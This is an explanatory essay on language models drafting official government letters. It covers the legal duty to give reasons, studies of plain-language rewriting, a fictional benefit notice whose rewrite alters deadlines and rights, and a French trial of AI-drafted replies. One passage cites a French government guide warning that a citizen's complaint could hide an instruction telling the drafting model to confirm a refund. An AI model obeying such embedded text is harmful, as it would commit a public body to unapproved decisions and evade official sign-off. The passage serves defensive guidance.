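# Language models in government letters and the duty to give reasons

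## The duty to give reasons and where a drafting model enters official letters

When a public authority refuses someone a benefit, a visa or a building permit, it normally sends a decision letter that states the outcome and the reasons for it. Many legal systems require the authority to tell the person affected why it decided as it did, an obligation called the duty to give reasons. Legislators and judges developed this duty with a human caseworker in mind, who reads the file, comes to a view and then writes it down.

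Public bodies now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of their writing. Some use them to reword standard notices, and others to answer enquiries, summarise files or draft a decision together with its reasons. How much this matters in law depends on what a letter has to achieve and which part of the caseworker's job the model does.

### What reasons are for

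Reasons serve, first of all, the person who receives the letter. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes the duty as a means of letting citizens understand a decision so that they can contest it. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, explained the link between understanding and contesting a decision in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993, available on BAILII). The Home Secretary fixed the number of years that each prisoner convicted of murder had to serve as punishment, and the prisoner learned only the date of a first review. Government lawyers argued that a prisoner who knew the facts of the crime could work out the rest. Lord Mustill disagreed, because the prisoner knew what material had been before the trial court but not what the Home Secretary had made of it,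 or whether he had considered anything else.

Courts also need the reasons for a decision. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Judges look for particular faults, such as a misread rule or an irrelevant consideration, and these rarely show in the outcome alone. Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, a set of textbook notes, describes a prison officer whose appeal board awarded him, without explanation, less than half of what an employment tribunal would have given. The Court of Appeal held that the board owed him reasons, because otherwise nobody could judge whether the award was lawful.

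Writing reasons can also affect the official. The Supreme Court of Canada observed in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019) that drafting reasons pushes decision-makers to examine their own thinking more carefully. A code of practice for English councillors applies the same idea, saying that councillors who intend to go against their officers' advice should state their planning reasons before the vote and have them recorded. This is a judicial and professional intuition more than a measured effect. It still deserves attention when officials use drafting software, because an applicant can read and a court can review a machine-written letter even though the official skipped the exercise of drafting the reasons.

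### What the law requires

English law has no general duty to give reasons. Lord Mustill accepted this in *Doody*, while holding that fairness required reasons for the prisoners in that case, and the UK Supreme Court repeated it in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). In January 1998 a minister told Parliament that a White Paper proposed a general statutory duty (Hansard, 1998), but Parliament never passed one. Instead there is a patchwork of particular duties, and the common law fills some of the gaps. Planning law shows how uneven these duties are. A council that refuses permission must state "clearly and precisely their full reasons", but councils had to summarise their reasons for granting permission only from 2003 until 2013, when the government repealed the requirement after complaints that it was burdensome.

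The Dover case arose from a large development in a protected landscape, which councillors approved in a form their own planning officers had advised against. The council's notice of permission ran to more than 50 pages and contained 183 conditions but no statement of reasons. Environmental regulations required one, so the council was in breach of them. Lord Carnwath also said that the common law would impose a duty to give reasons by itself in some cases, typically where a council approves a scheme against strong public opposition and its officers' advice, and departs from important policies. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to quash the permission. It did not let the council supply reasons afterwards, and noted that in three years nobody there had tried to write them.

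English courts judge the quality of reasons by the test in the House of Lords case *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Building's *South Bucks DC v Porter (No 2)* reports that the Court of Appeal had found a planning inspector's reasons insufficient, and that the Lords allowed Mrs Porter's appeal. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can understand why the matter was decided as it was and what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". Reasons can be brief and need not mention every consideration, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker got the law wrong. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused them real prejudice. Lord Brown was writing about letters to parties who already knew the issues and the arguments, which is true of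 most developers but less often of people claiming a disability benefit.

Under section 555(e) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, published on the federal site govinfo, a federal agency that denies a written application made in connection with an agency proceeding must give prompt notice and "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. In formal proceedings, the Act requires findings and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion.

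American courts then test whether the explanation shows a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to the road-safety agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had doubted that automatic belts would do much good if drivers could detach them, but it had not explained why it could not require belts that do not detach. How much the test demands is a matter of judgement. A partial dissent applied it to the agency's reasoning on belts and found that reasoning adequate, though "by no means a model". The case concerned a general rule, but courts use the same standard for individual decisions.

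Canada's leading case on the duty to give reasons is *Baker v Canada* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with Canadian-born children, asked to apply for residence without leaving the country, and an immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons. Her lawyer obtained the notes that a junior officer had written for the colleague who decided. The Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness requires written reasons where a decision matters greatly to the individual, and it accepted the notes as the reasons. It quashed the refusal because the notes gave a reasonable observer cause to suspect bias. A polished letter composed from the same file might well have left out the passages that raised that suspicion.

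Under *Vavilov*, a reviewing court starts from the decision-maker's written reasons and asks whether the chain of reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law. Those reasons must justify the outcome, even if other reasons could have justified it. The decision-maker must also address the main points the person raised, and the more severe the consequences for that person, the more the reasons must reflect them.

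European Union law sets out the duty at treaty level. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes reasons in the right to good administration. Both bind the EU's own institutions and agencies. National authorities have a similar obligation under the general principles of EU law when they apply that law. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on how the duty applies when EU bodies rely on artificial intelligence, concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear.

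Germany, unlike England, has a general statute requiring authorities to give reasons. Under section 39 of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority that issues a written or electronic decision must state the essential facts and legal considerations behind it. An exception from the mainframe era lets an authority omit the reasons if it issues similar decisions in large numbers, or issues decisions with the help of automatic equipment, and the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. The drafters had printed tax and fee notices in mind and had no occasion to consider whether a language model counts as such equipment.

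In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), Australia's High Court refused to create a general common-law duty to give reasons. The case concerned a civil servant who had lost an appeal over a promotion and wanted to know why. In Australia the duty comes mostly from legislation. A federal Act of 1977 already let many people request a written statement of findings, evidence and reasons. Queensland passed a similar Act in 1991, New South Wales passed its own legislation in 1997, and the federal Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 gives a comparable right for decisions that the tribunal can review. Under such statutes, an official may write the statement weeks after making the decision.

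### The reasons that led to a decision and the reasons that would justify it

Suppose a licensing officer refuses a street trader a licence because she has confused him with someone who has a criminal record. A colleague later notices that his pitch would have blocked a fire exit. That would justify the refusal, but it was not the officer's reason. If the letter mentions only the fire exit, the trader will spend his appeal arguing about that and will never learn that the officer mistook him for someone else.

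The grounds of a decision are the facts, rules and judgements that actually led the official to it. After-the-fact reasons are composed once the decision has been made, and they may not match the grounds. Courts dealt with this difference long before computers could write letters.

The main English authority is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1995. Mr Ermakov had moved from Greece and applied to the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no answer and refused him as intentionally homeless. After he went to court, a council officer swore that the real reason was that he had accommodation available in Greece. The judges quashed the decision and sent the case back to the council to be decided again (a remittal). They would admit later evidence to correct a slip of the pen or clarify an unclear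 phrase, but its function should be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". If councils could replace their reasons in court, they would write careless letters, and judges would have to hold long hearings to find out whether the "true" reasons were second thoughts.

The main worry about reasons given later is that an official may offer them in complete honesty and still go beyond what anyone had in mind at the time, as Laws J warned in a school exclusion case. The England and Wales High Court faced this risk in *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001). A college committee spent a day and a half on a student's appeal over her marks, then sent her a letter that dealt only with inconsistencies in some records. Three months later she received a second letter with reasons on the substance. The head of the college had signed it, although he had not sat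 on the committee, and the judge assumed that lawyers had helped to draft it.

The judge accepted the second letter, "not without considerable hesitation", because the committee's chairman had confirmed its contents in evidence, it filled a gap without contradicting the earlier letter, and little was at stake. The judge also said that a court considering late reasons should ask whether they fit the original ones, whether they are clearly the reasons of the whole committee, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to support the result. It should also ask how long the delay was and whether proceedings had begun. He wanted much closer scrutiny where important human rights are involved, as in asylum cases. These questions all still apply if a language model takes the place of the college's lawyers.

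American law had adopted a similar rule half a century before *Ermakov*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan under which those shares, unlike everyone else's, could not convert into new stock. It based this restriction on principles of fairness that it thought courts had already established, but the justices found that courts had not established them. Before the Court, the Commission argued instead from its own experience of reorganisations. That might have been a good ground, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The Court therefore had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Congress had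 entrusted the judgement to the Commission, and neither a court nor a lawyer could exercise it on the Commission's behalf.

Courts are more generous to other institutions than to agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, by Kevin Stack, points out that American judges uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and affirm lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Justice Black questioned the value of the stricter rule for agencies. Dissenting in 1943, he thought the majority was merely making the Commission "use more words", and later events gave him some support. When the case returned in 1947, the Commission had recast its rationale and reached the same result, and this time the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. Similarly, in the English dispute discussed in UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013), the council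 had retaken its planning decision with proper reasons and approved the development again by the time a parish's appeal came on. Since 2015, English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

So the rule often delays a result without changing it. It matters in the cases, which nobody can identify in advance, where an official who has to state the real ground for a decision finds that it does not justify the decision. German law strikes a different balance. Section 39 requires the authority to state the considerations that led to its decision, but another section of the same Act lets it supply missing reasons later, even while a case is before the administrative courts.

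People do not know their own motives very well either, and many officials have always decided first and written afterwards. But the law requires a caseworker to state which facts she accepted, which rule she applied and what she made of the evidence, not to describe her mental processes. She can note those grounds down at the time. The note lets anyone compare the letter with the grounds, whoever or whatever drafted the letter, and the comparison is impossible without it.

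### Which letters carry the duty

Many official letters do not contain a decision. Officials send notices to tell people about an amount due, a deadline, a change in the rules or a document they have to supply, and they send replies to answer enquiries or complaints. The duty to give reasons usually applies only to decision letters, but a letter can be a decision whatever its title. Tax assessments and penalties are decisions, though they usually arrive as "notices", and an official who turns down a request while answering a complaint may also have made a decision.

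Even ordinary notices and replies can cause legal harm. A notice often has operative content, meaning the parts of a letter with legal effect, such as the outcome, amounts, conditions, deadlines and appeal rights. A mistake in these parts can make the reader lose money or the chance to appeal. Wrong advice in a reply can lead someone not to claim, and under English law a sufficiently clear promise may bind the body that made it.

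### How a language model writes, and where it comes in

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then train it further, on examples and ratings, to follow instructions. When an official types a request, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, selects one, adds it and repeats the process until the letter is complete. Any information it uses about the particular case must be in that text, which can include the request, documents the official attached and passages a search tool fetched. Everything else comes from training, including the usual structure of a refusal letter and a general knowledge of law that may be out of date or belong to another country.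 Where the file has a gap, the program can fill it with fluent sentences that present nonexistent facts, quotations, documents or rulings as real, which is often called hallucination. Many current models also generate pages of working before they answer, but these pages do not record what an official thought.

If a caseworker asks a language model for the reasons for refusing an application, she will get reasons that would justify a refusal. Unless she told the model her own grounds, the reasons will match them only by chance. A more capable model makes a mismatch harder to spot because it will find a better justification in the same file.

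A drafting assistant is a language model set up to help officials write letters, replies or decisions. It can enter the work at these points, listed roughly by how much of the caseworker's job it takes over:

1. Rewriting. The official has a finished text and wants it plainer or shorter.
2. Replying. The program drafts an answer from the citizen's message, with or without approved guidance to draw on.
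3. Searching policy. It looks for the rules and internal guidance that seem to apply to the case.
4. Summarising the file. The caseworker reads a digest before the evidence or instead of it, which raises the separate legal question of whether she has considered the material itself.
5. Writing reasons for a decision already made. The official supplies the outcome, perhaps with a few notes, and the program supplies the explanation.
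6. Proposing the outcome. The program recommends a result with reasons attached, and the official accepts or changes it. If no official stands in between, EU law has separate rules for the automated decision that results.

Searching and summarising can shape a decision, even though they look clerical and an office may not think of them as part of it. A caseworker cannot apply a rule that the search missed or weigh a medical report that the summary left out, and the finished letter will not show either omission. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue from English administrative law that a decision is a process that begins well before anyone announces a result, and that organisations should therefore keep records at each stage. They describe an "unwitting opacity" in which the people running a system do not think to record what a reviewer will later need.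 For a drafting assistant, the records a reviewer needs would include the instruction the official typed, the documents the program received and the draft before anybody edited it.

Most public bodies that use these tools rely on sign-off, an official's approval of a drafted text before issue. Its value depends on how carefully the official checks the draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a particular danger when a letter is well written. To catch an error in such a letter, the official has to go back to the file, which takes time that the software was usually bought to save.

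### What can go wrong

Rewriting a letter can change its legal meaning. "You may appeal within 28 days of the date of this letter" and "you have 28 days from when you get this letter to appeal" sound the same to most people but set different deadlines. A rewrite can also change "must" to "should", or remove a condition on a payment to shorten a sentence. Human editors make these mistakes too. An official can find them by comparing the old and new texts line by line, if someone has kept the old one.

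Hidden grounds are harder to detect, because the letter may contain no false statement of fact or law. It gives respectable reasons, but not the ones on which the official acted. This undermines all the purposes of the duty, because the applicant contests the wrong point, the court reviews an argument that nobody relied on, and the official never has to face the actual ground. The risk arises most directly when someone writes reasons for a decision already made, but also when an official accepts a proposed outcome on a hunch and adopts the program's explanation as her own.

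The remaining harm is a uniform tone. Governments have long used standard wording, and some of it is useful because people in the same position should get the same answer. Danish law allows stock phrases as long as the explanation relates to the circumstances of the case. English judges have objected when that connection was missing, and the judge in *Nash* recalled a legal aid committee whose reasons were no more than "a virtually meaningless generalisation". Readers can recognise a printed form, but a language model can work an applicant's name, her street and her son's illness into the same regretful paragraphs that thousands of others receive. She then cannot tell from the letter whether anyone considered what she wrote.

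## Rewriting official notices in plain language

Rewording a finished letter is the smallest job an official can give a drafting assistant, usually so that more people can understand the letter. Before chatbots existed, psychologists were already studying why legal text is hard to read, and their clearest results are about sentence structure more than vocabulary.

### Why legal text is hard to read

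*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compares contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, using a corpus of about ten million words. The contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses. A centre-embedded clause sits in the middle of another one, as in "the award that the council made on the information you gave in your claim ends on 8 March". The reader has to hold "the award" in memory for twelve words before learning what happens to it.

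In two experiments with 184 participants, people remembered and understood less of the excerpts that had these features than of versions without them. This was true even of experienced readers, and embedded clauses harmed recall most. A related experiment, *What did I sign?*, found that people with less language experience understood less of a contract, but no sign that plain wording helped them more than it helped stronger readers. A plain letter should therefore help most recipients without closing the gap between weaker and stronger readers.

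Plain language also helps lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports that the same researchers gave the comprehension tasks to more than 100 lawyers, who recalled about 45% of a text in legal style and just over 50% of a plain version. Non-lawyers had recalled about 38% and 45 to 50%, so they did about as well with the plain version as lawyers did with the legal one.

In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to use clear language in letters, forms, notices and other documents that people need to get a benefit or comply with a requirement (*What Is the Plain Writing Act of 2010?*, 2025). Readers cannot enforce the Act in court. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, count it among decades of American efforts to simplify legal language that have had "little to no success". The European Union also promotes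 plain language in public documents, but results vary between member states, according to *SimplifyMyText* (2025).

### What clearer letters changed

Two large field trials measured what people did after they received a clearer document, not only whether they understood it. In New York City, people given a summons for a minor offence, such as drinking in public, must appear in court some weeks later, or the court issues a warrant for their arrest. About 40% used to miss the date. The old form had the court date near the bottom, under details about the defendant and the offence, and mentioned the warrant only on the back. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah helped the city move the date and place to the top and put the warning about the warrant in bold type on the front, as they report in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020).

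Police officers switched to the new form at different times, as they used up their old pads or received new ones. The researchers could therefore compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form cut missed appearances by 6.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 47%. In a separate online test, 725 New York residents looked at one of the two forms and then did a short unrelated task. Even with the new form, only 38% could then recall the court date, compared with 19% with the old one.

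Belgium's tax authority ran a much larger trial over three fiscal years, randomly assigning about 2.5 million taxpayers to receive new versions of its letters while about four million received the usual ones. J-PAL's *The Impact of Different Messaging Strategies on Tax Compliance in Belgium* reports that the basic change was to shorten the letters while keeping the information people needed to act. Some versions also spelled out the penalties. Letters that did both raised timely payment of a first bill by only 1.4%, but among people who had missed a deadline and received a reminder, payment rose by 26% and filing by 17%. Simplifying the reminders cost about $83,000, and the researchers estimated that simplified letters could have brought in $18.4 million in extra tax.

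People, not language models, rewrote the documents in both trials. They mainly made the date, place, amount or penalty more prominent and cut or moved the material around it. The benefit depends on those details being right. If the new summons form had shown the wrong court date, more people would have remembered the wrong date.

### How well language models simplify

The largest test of machine simplification is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 31 short texts from six fields, including law. They wrote multiple-choice questions from the originals without seeing the rewrites, then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original, the simplified text or both. Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of questions correctly, and readers of the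 simplified texts 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research papers but only 3.5 for legal texts. Readers also became more confident in their answers, including those about law. This is good if the rewrite is accurate, but confident readers are also less likely to check a rewrite that is wrong.

Google's researchers had a second model break each original into separate claims, check the rewrite for them and give penalty points for anything lost, added or distorted. They used these scores, together with readability ratings, to refine the instructions over 824 rounds. An untrue addition received four points, a missing claim two, and a loss of specific detail one. Those weights are sensible for a news article, but if they were applied to an official notice, shortening "within one month of the date of this letter" to "within a month" would count among the mildest errors.

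In a Quebec study, *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 passages from standard French-language insurance forms. Five law students then rated, from one to ten, how well each version conveyed the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. They deducted points for invented or omitted facts, inconsistent terms and statements that contradicted the source. The students barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, largely because two of them were much stricter than the other three. They saw each passage without the rest of the contract, which must have made the task harder. Even so, the result suggests that an office cannot establish that a rewrite is safe by asking one legally trained colleague.

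The researchers also compared automatic measures of meaning with the students' average marks. BERTScore, a widely used measure, gave a higher mark than the students in 82% of cases. JUDGEBERT, a small model the researchers trained on the students' marks, never gave a test passage a higher mark than the students did, and it followed their averages fairly well. But it predicts the average opinion of students who disagreed with each other, and it was trained only on insurance texts.

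Amsterdam's city government runs its own tests of language models for municipal use. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models, partly on 1,311 pairs of complex and simple sentences from the city's own communications. They measured simplification with SARI, which compares the words a program kept, cut and added with those in a human simplification. All but a few models scored four on the city's five-point scale. Only GEITje 7B Ultra, a small Dutch model, scored five, and it was in the lowest band for factual accuracy. Samson and colleagues warn that such scores are only proxies and recommend testing a model on the actual task before using it.

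Very simple language may be riskier than ordinary plain language. *German4All* (2025) used a language model to judge more than 131,000 pairs of general German texts and paraphrases, and found that the paraphrases at the simplest levels preserved the content only approximately. This matters because officials often set a reading level for the program to reach. The State of Georgia's *Plain Language Requirements*, for instance, includes example instructions for AI-written public documents that set a level children of about 11 to 14 can read.

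Staff at Italy's National Institute of Social Security (INPS) simplified more than 700 texts by hand, raising their average on Gulpease, an Italian readability score, from 57 to 64. INPS then had a language model rewrite pages describing its services and surveyed 1,620 people. The OECD's *Text Simplification for Citizens with GenAI* reports that respondents preferred the model's version to the original more than 70% of the time and rated it about 11% higher for clarity. It calls legal precision a major challenge that human oversight must address, but gives no count of legal errors. The test also used general web pages, which do not set a deadline for a particular person.

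GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 are several generations old, and current models very probably make fewer outright mistakes. But none of these studies measured how often a rewritten notice would misstate a deadline. They measured comprehension, preference or similarity, mostly on single sentences or short passages, whereas in a real notice a deadline in the last paragraph may depend on a date at the top.

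### A housing-benefit notice and a rewrite that goes wrong

The following notice is fictional, as are the council and its rules. Bold type marks the words that the rewrite changes or drops.

> **Ashcombe District Council, 3 March 2026**
>
> Dear Ms Harte,
>
> We have decided to end your housing benefit because your **capital** is more than £16,000. "Capital" means savings, investments and any land or building that you own apart from your home. Your last day of benefit is 8 March 2026.
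>
> You **must** send us statements for all your accounts by 17 March 2026 so that we can review your council tax reduction.
>
> We will pay housing benefit again from 9 March 2026 if your capital was £16,000 or less on that date **and we receive proof of this by 7 April 2026**.
>
> You have **the right to appeal to an independent tribunal**. We must receive your written appeal within one month of **the date of this letter**.

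An official asks a drafting assistant to make the notice shorter and clearer, and gets this:

> Dear Ms Harte,
>
> Your housing benefit is ending because you have more than £16,000 in **savings**. Your last day of benefit is 8 March 2026.
>
> You **should** send us statements for all your accounts by 17 March 2026 so we can review your council tax reduction.
>
> We will start your housing benefit again from 9 March 2026 if your savings were £16,000 or less on that date.
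>
> If you are unhappy with our decision, **please get in touch** within a month of **getting this letter** and we will talk it through with you.

The rewrite makes five changes that could hurt Ms Harte. A busy official could still easily approve it, because it is fluent and contains no invented facts.

| Change | Original | Rewrite | What it could cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty becomes advice | "must send" | "should send" | She puts the request aside, and the council suspends her council tax reduction. |
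| A condition disappears | "and we receive proof of this by 7 April 2026" | nothing | She sends proof on 4 May. The council treats it as a new claim, and she loses eight weeks of benefit, or £1,040 at £130 a week. |
| A near-synonym replaces a defined term | "capital", with its definition | "savings" | She has £9,000 in the bank and half of her late mother's house. She thinks the council has misread her bank balance and argues about the wrong thing. |
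| The start of the time limit moves | "the date of this letter" | "getting this letter" | The letter arrives on 9 March, so she counts to 9 April. Her time ran out on 3 April. |
| A right becomes an invitation | "the right to appeal to an independent tribunal" | "please get in touch" | She phones, and someone explains the decision to her politely. She believes she has challenged it, but she has not appealed. |

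The change from "capital" to "savings" also affects the duty to give reasons. The council stopped the benefit because of the house, and a reader of the original could have worked that out from the definition. The rewrite gives her a reason that is false in her case, although nobody had asked the program to change the reasons. The substitution could also cause trouble years later if she claims again and does not declare the house because she has only heard about savings.

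Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which are interchangeable in everyday speech, although Quebec law defines a vehicle broadly enough to include a bicycle. Their marking scheme did not count a swap between the two as an inconsistency if the model used the new word throughout, so a rewrite could be marked consistent even though it changed the legal meaning.

A model can also change "and" to "or" between two conditions, so that meeting one of them seems to be enough, or add a reassurance such as "you do not need to do anything else". If it uses two words for one thing, the reader is left wondering whether "your award" and "your payment" are different. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), which classifies such mistakes, treats an omission as an error only if the missing fact matters for the purpose of the rewrite. A language learner,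 for example, can do without some technical details in a science article. The operative content of an official notice always matters, so there is less room to argue that leaving some of it out is acceptable.

Readability scores would not catch these errors and might reward some of them. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula produces a US school grade from two quantities:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

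Swapping "must" and "should" doesn't change the reading grade, because each word has one syllable. The missing condition was ten words long, so cutting it from its sentence lowers the sentence-length part of the formula by 3.9 grades, which a dashboard would show as an improvement.

### When the decision and its summary conflict

A cautious body might keep its formal decision and send a plain summary with it. If the two disagree, the formal decision normally governs, because only it has legal effect. Suppose Ms Harte relies on the summary and appeals on 8 April, which is too late. She can ask the tribunal to accept the appeal anyway, and a summary from the council itself is a good excuse, but she has lost her right to appeal and now depends on the tribunal's discretion. The rule is hardest on the people the council wrote the summary for, since they are the least able to check it against the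 decision.

The position is different if the council sends only the rewrite and keeps the original on file. In *Anufrijeva* (2003), an English case, an official had refused a woman's asylum claim in an internal note, and the authorities stopped her income support months before anyone told her about the refusal. The House of Lords held that the refusal had no legal effect until the government told her about it. By the same reasoning, a council would struggle to hold Ms Harte to a deadline for proof that appeared only in the original.

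Legal systems differ on who bears the loss when a person relies on an official mistake. German law puts much of the risk of a wrong appeal notice on the authority. Under section 58 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, a person who received incorrect instructions about an appeal, or none, generally has a year to bring it instead of the usual month. American federal law is much harsher where public money is concerned. In *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed its out-of-date advice and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow.

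Private companies have less protection. Beauchemin and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect the passenger to know which information was accurate.

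A public body can avoid most of this by issuing one plain document that is itself the decision. If it also wants a separate summary, it can copy the operative content word for word.

### Does precision require hard prose?

The MIT researchers asked a second group of more than 100 lawyers to rate contract excerpts, and the lawyers rated the plain versions as equally enforceable and better overall. On sentence structure, the experiments give little support to some lawyers who would cite Ms Harte's notice as proof that legal wording is difficult for a reason and that anyone who softens it will change the law.

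Ken Adams, a contract drafting specialist who dislikes legalese, questions how much those ratings prove. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he points out that two excerpts with the same meaning must be equally enforceable, so the question tests nothing. He also suspects that the excerpts left out the phrases lawyers actually argue about, such as "indemnify and hold harmless", where a simpler version could arguably mean something else. In Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*, he responds to the earlier experiments by defending defined terms as a useful tool and rejecting the idea that drafters should stop defining terms mid-sentence.

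Martínez and colleagues have since studied where the difficult style comes from. They asked 200 people without legal roles to write either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about someone committing it. Centre-embedded clauses appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories. Adams objects, in Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, that laws are a more constrained kind of prose than stories. A further experiment partly answers this objection. In it, 80 people set out the elements of a crime and its punishment, either as lawmakers or as tour guides warning foreign visitors. Centre-embedded clauses appeared in 54.6% of the lawmakers' sentences and 25.7% of the guides', although the content was much the same. So people seem to write tangled laws partly because they think that is how law sounds. The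 experiment does not show that a court could apply the tour guides' versions as law.

The two sides are mostly talking about different things. The experiments are good evidence that writers can simplify sentences with little or no loss of legal meaning, while Adams's strongest examples concern particular terms. All five errors in Ms Harte's letter come from changed terms or missing content, and none was needed to make the letter easier to read. The council could have kept both conditions in the longest sentence by putting them in a list. It could also have replaced "within one month of the date of this letter" with "by 3 April 2026", which is plainer and more exact.

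Official instructions do not always make this distinction. California Assembly bill *AB 2360* (2026) would require state agencies to write every document in plain language, "avoiding technical terms as much as possible". A model that followed this literally would remove "capital" from the notice. Georgia's example instructions are safer on this point because they include a check that the draft matches the agency's approved terminology.

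California's Office of Data and Innovation rewrote letters asking businesses to check their tax returns, editing the drafts in live sessions with the tax department team responsible for the letters to make sure the substance was right. The office's *Respecting taxpayers' time through clear communication* reports that the sessions sometimes cleared up ambiguities in the original wording. When a sentence has two possible meanings, a human editor can ask the team which one it intended, but a language model may choose one and write it clearly, without anyone in the office learning that the original was ambiguous.

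## Drafting replies to citizens and what happens to tone

When an official uses a drafting assistant to reply to a member of the public, there is no original text to compare the draft with, as there would be for a rewrite. The official starts from the person's message, which may be angry or muddled, and the assistant has to work out what the letter should say as well as how to word it. The assistant also sets the tone, and since one model may serve a whole department, everyone who writes in may get much the same tone back.

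### From the incoming message to the signed reply

Suppose a man complains to a housing benefits office. He told the office that he had moved, but it took five months to record the change and now wants €640 back. The software first gives the model the man's message and an instruction about what to write. It may also add policy lines, which are paragraphs a department has approved for use on a subject, or the office's past replies to similar messages. The model writes a draft, the official edits it, and it becomes the office's answer once signed off.

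Policy lines are reliable if somebody keeps them up to date, but they describe the rules, not the man's case. Past replies show how the office really answers people, but the model may copy their mistakes as well as their tone. Neither contains the reason it took five months to record a change of address. Unless the official checks the file and adds that reason, the model will either leave out the delay or make up an explanation for it.

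Members of the public write the incoming messages, which creates a security problem. The *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), which the French state's digital directorate (DINUM) wrote for civil servants, warns that people can hide instructions to a model inside a document. A complaint could contain a line telling the model to confirm a refund. The guide tells officials never to let AI send emails to the public without supervision. An official who reads the draft properly should notice a refund that nobody approved.

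An official can set the tone with a few words in the instruction. One of the guide's sample instructions is to write an email of at most ten lines in a formal tone. If the official doesn't specify a tone, the draft will have the model's usual one, which comes largely from how its developer trained it and not from any decision by the office.

### The French trial

On the French government's Services Publics+ site, people comment on their dealings with public bodies, and the body concerned replies. In October 2023 the government began a trial in which 1,000 volunteer officials would use generative AI to draft these replies. *Stanislas Guerini expérimente l'intelligence artificielle générative dans les services publics* (Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques, 2023), the launch announcement, said that officials would supervise and modify each reply before sending it, and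 that the data was completely anonymised. It did not name the model, but said that the state had started work on its own open-source model.

Anonymising the comments protects the people who wrote them but limits what a draft can contain. Without the complainant's identity, a model cannot look up their file. The draft can include an explanation of a procedure, an apology and a suggested contact, but the official has to add anything more specific.

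The Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques published early results after two months, in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023). By then AI was helping with half of all replies in the services that had volunteered. The directorate for public transformation (DITP), which runs the site, published more results in a press release, *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025).

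| | December 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 3 days, down from 7 | 3 days, down from 19 |
| Users | 74% satisfied with the reply | 68% found replies useful with AI, 57% without |
| Officials | 70% felt positive about using the tool | 75% considered it useful |

Both releases say that replies took three days with the tool, but they give different figures for how long replies took before. The saving is either four days or sixteen, and neither release explains the difference. Slower services may have joined between the two releases, or the directorate may have compared different periods.

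The gap between 68% and 57% is hard to interpret. Officials could choose whether to use a suggestion, so the AI-assisted replies may have gone to people with easier questions. Those replies also arrived sooner, and someone who gets an answer in three days can often do more with it than someone who waits nearly three weeks, even if the wording is identical. The release does not give the number of people who answered the survey. To separate the effect of wording from that of speed, the directorate would have to assign the tool to comments at random and send both kinds of reply after the same delay.

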